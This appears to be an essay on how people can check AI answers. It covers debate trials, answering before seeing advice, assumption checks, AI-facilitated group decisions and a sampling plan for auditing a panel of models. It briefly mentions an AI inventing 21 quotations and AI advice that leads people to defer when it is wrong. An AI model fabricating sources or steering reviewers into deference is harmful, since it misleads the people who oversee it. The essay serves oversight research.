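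Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in several arrangements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after they talked to a single adviser.

This is evidence that people can correct themselves, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing between two options. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in their final scores is too small to be conclusive.

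Carro and colleagues got better results by combining the answers of several people who had read a debate separately. A majority vote was right 62.5 per cent of the time, or 65.3 per cent with votes weighted by confidence. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. Judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges.

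### Ways to make people look at the grounds

A reviewer who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer at least forms an independent view. For example, if an AI is right on 90 of 100 two-option questions, a reviewer working alone is right on 70 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 34 questions, including seven of the AI's ten errors. If the reviewer reads the AI's answer first and goes along with wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer will dispute only two of the ten errors. The drawback of answering first is that the reviewer has to answer all 100 questions and then look again at 34.

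Tsuchiya and Baba's participants showed that writing down an answer does not make people stick to it. The organisation therefore has to treat a disagreement between the reviewer's initial answer and the AI's as a warning, whatever the reviewer decides after reading the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes this idea further and reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

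Answering first is one of several methods, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, that make people think before they can accept advice. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such methods reduced over-reliance but took more effort. People may also need the option to answer "I don't know" instead of yes or no. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to give that answer, even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded.

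Links to the exact passage behind a claim make the claim easier to check, which should make people less likely to defer to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate. With links, a reviewer would have found the 21 invented quotations in *Noland* quickly, because there would have been no passage to open. None of the trials above tested such links, so their benefit is an inference. A link also leads only to evidence the answer already uses. The councillor who followed a link to the library's May total would find the right number but would not see any evidence the answer left out.

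An explanation is easier to check when it includes a detail the reader can verify directly, such as a page number, a sum or a place on a scan. A car buyer can check "The photograph shows no rust on the left sill" by looking at the car, but has no similar way to check "The price reflects the car's good overall condition." Radiologists could make similar checks on GPT-4's reasoning because they had the scans. This may be part of why the reasoning seemed to help them, though the comparison on matched cases doesn't settle this.

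Listing assumptions also covers what an answer leaves out. American intelligence analysts use a procedure called the *key assumptions check*. They write down their main judgement and every premise it depends on, including those that seem too obvious to state. For each premise, they ask why it must be true, whether it could have been true once but no longer is, and what evidence would show it is false. They then separate well-supported premises from those that need a caveat or more evidence.

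The procedure fits the problem of shared errors well, but the trials described here did not test it on AI answers, nor did they test simpler lists of assumptions. A model that overlooked an assumption when it answered will probably leave it off the list too. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised the accuracy of a group of models. A list also takes time to write, and a long one makes the important premise easy to miss. It seems sensible to have somebody who knows the subject write the list, or at least add to it, and to keep only the assumptions that would change the answer.

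### AI that helps people check one another

AI can also run the discussion and leave the answer to people. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from November 2026 with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group chatted for at least five minutes and chose one of three candidates for a university post. In this hidden-profile task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate.

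In a third of the groups, GPT-5 sent messages to everyone. In another third it wrote to each member privately, and the rest had no help. GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. It did not have the candidates' ratings or the name of the best candidate, and it wrote only when the output of another prompt indicated that a message would help.

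Without help, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent). With either kind of help, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent). Groups that received shared messages also revealed more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. Private messages had no significant effect on how many of these facts groups revealed.

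The main result is less simple than it looks, because it counts only unanimous groups. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues published imply the following numbers:

| | Groups | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 46 | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| Private messages | 46 | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| Messages to the group | 46 | 38 | 26 | 12 |

Help from the AI made groups more likely to agree, both on the right candidate and on a wrong one. Members already had a reason to agree, since they earned a bonus only if all three voted for the best candidate. Unanimous groups were right 65 per cent of the time without help and 69 per cent with it, a small difference given how few groups there were. Unanimity alone therefore deserves about the same trust with or without an AI running the meeting.

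*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which 281 groups of five chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, some had a human facilitator, some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, and some had no help. Groups with GPT-4o shared more information, but neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly improved the choice.

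The difference between the tasks probably matters. In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, while members in the other trial started with different favourites and so had something to argue about. GPT-4o is also an older model, and it sent a message every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed one. It would be worth repeating the newer trial with groups whose members all start with the same wrong answer.

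### A review plan for a thousand answers

Suppose a panel of models answers 1,000 questions for a company. The models are unanimous on 900, and 5 per cent of those answers are wrong. They split on the other 100, and the majority's answer is wrong on 35 per cent of those.

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Answers to check for each error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 45 | 20 |
| Split | 100 | 35 | About 3 |
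| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 |

The company should start by reviewing the answers with split votes. If it reviews only those, it will miss 45 of the 80 errors, or 56 per cent, even if its reviewers never make a mistake. It will also have no way of noticing, because every error in its records will come from a split vote. After a few months, this will look like proof that unanimous answers are safe.

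The remedy is to check a random sample of the unanimous answers too. If reviewers pick the answers that look odd, they will miss errors in the fluent ones. A random audit of 60 will find three errors on average, which brings the expected total found to 38 of 80. The audit catches few errors, but its purpose is to estimate how many are left. If it finds three in 60, the true error rate is probably between 1 and 14 per cent, which is a wide range but enough to show that some of the unanimous answers are wrong.

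An audit of 60 answers can find no errors even when more than 40 of the company's 900 answers are wrong. If 5 per cent of the answers are wrong, each audited answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent (slightly less here, because the sample comes from only 900 answers). About one audit in 22 would therefore find no errors even though the company had 45 wrong answers on file. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a clean audit of 60 rules out only error rates above roughly 5 per cent.

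A handy approximation is three divided by the number of answers audited, here 3/60, or 5 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent in this batch, the company would need to audit about 255 answers without finding an error. It can spread the audit over several batches if the models and the kind of question stay the same, but it would then need closer to 300 answers.

This assumes that the auditors catch every error they see. If they catch only 60 per cent, a true error rate of 5 per cent looks like 3 per cent, and the chance of a clean audit rises to 16 per cent. The trials suggest that auditors should not see how the models voted, since visible agreement made Mishra and colleagues' participants less likely to reject wrong advice. They also suggest that auditors should learn how their earlier verdicts turned out and have enough time. The company can also slip in a few answers it knows are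 wrong to measure how many the auditors catch.

When an audit finds an error, the next step is to look for its cause. Each wrong answer in the sample represents about 15 in the batch, and some of these may share its false premise. If an answer was wrong because the library's May report left out e-books, somebody should find every other answer that used that report. This could catch more errors than another random audit of the same size.

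### Taking one answer apart

Suppose one of the 60 audited answers is about a lease. A tenant who gives notice on 1 March pastes in clause 8, which requires one month's notice, and asks for the earliest move-out date. All the models answer 1 April. Toulmin's terms help identify what the auditor should check.

| Part | In this answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tenant can leave on 1 April |
| Grounds | Clause 8 requires one month's notice, and the tenant gives notice on 1 March |
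| Assumption | Clause 8 is still in force |
| A test that could fail | Open the signed lease and all later amendments, and look for a change to the notice period |

The auditor can find the assumption by asking how the answer could be wrong even if all the grounds were true. In this case, an amendment from last year might have extended the notice period to two months. If so, the tenant can't leave until 1 May.

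Several other checks would not have caught the wrong date. Another model given the same clause would have produced the same date. Recounting the days would have given 1 April again, and a link to clause 8 would have led to genuine wording.

An auditor benefits from deciding what would count as a failure before opening the file. One who writes "any later document that mentions notice" knows what to look for, while one who just wants to confirm that the lease supports the answer may read clause 8, find that it does, and stop. A wrong answer will still pass if the amendment that contradicts it is missing from the landlord's file. The test also doesn't cover laws that override what some leases say.

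### Are people good enough to check?

One objection to having people check AI answers is that they are slower than models and often worse at judging answers. There is good evidence for this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Their own participants judged 62 to 67 per cent of the car prices correctly, depending on what they saw, and would have got 75 per cent right by always following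 the AI.

Suppose the reviewers in the company's plan read all 900 unanimous answers and behave like the people who saw GPT-5.1's assessments agree. They would reject 25 per cent of the 45 wrong answers, which is about 11, and 20 per cent of the 855 right ones, which is 171. The company would be much better off without them. Professional reviewers would probably do better than people judging used cars, but it is hard for any reviewer to improve on a panel that is right 95 per cent of the time.

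The objection is therefore right about people who reread an answer and say whether it convinces them, but it is much weaker against people who look something up. The tenant doesn't need better judgement than the models to find an amendment in a drawer, and the councillor doesn't need to be good at statistics to see that only one of the two reports has a line for e-books. A reviewer who finds nothing to contradict an answer should let it stand, however odd it sounds, or mark it as unchecked. That rule would prevent most of the 171 mistaken rejections.

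An AI agent with access to the landlord's files could search every lease for amendments, probably faster and more thoroughly than a clerk. This would still be verification, because the files could contradict the models' answers. People would then be most useful for checking records and places the agent can't reach, and for auditing a sample of its work. In the review plan, they check 160 answers instead of 1,000, which at ten minutes each takes about 27 hours instead of 167.
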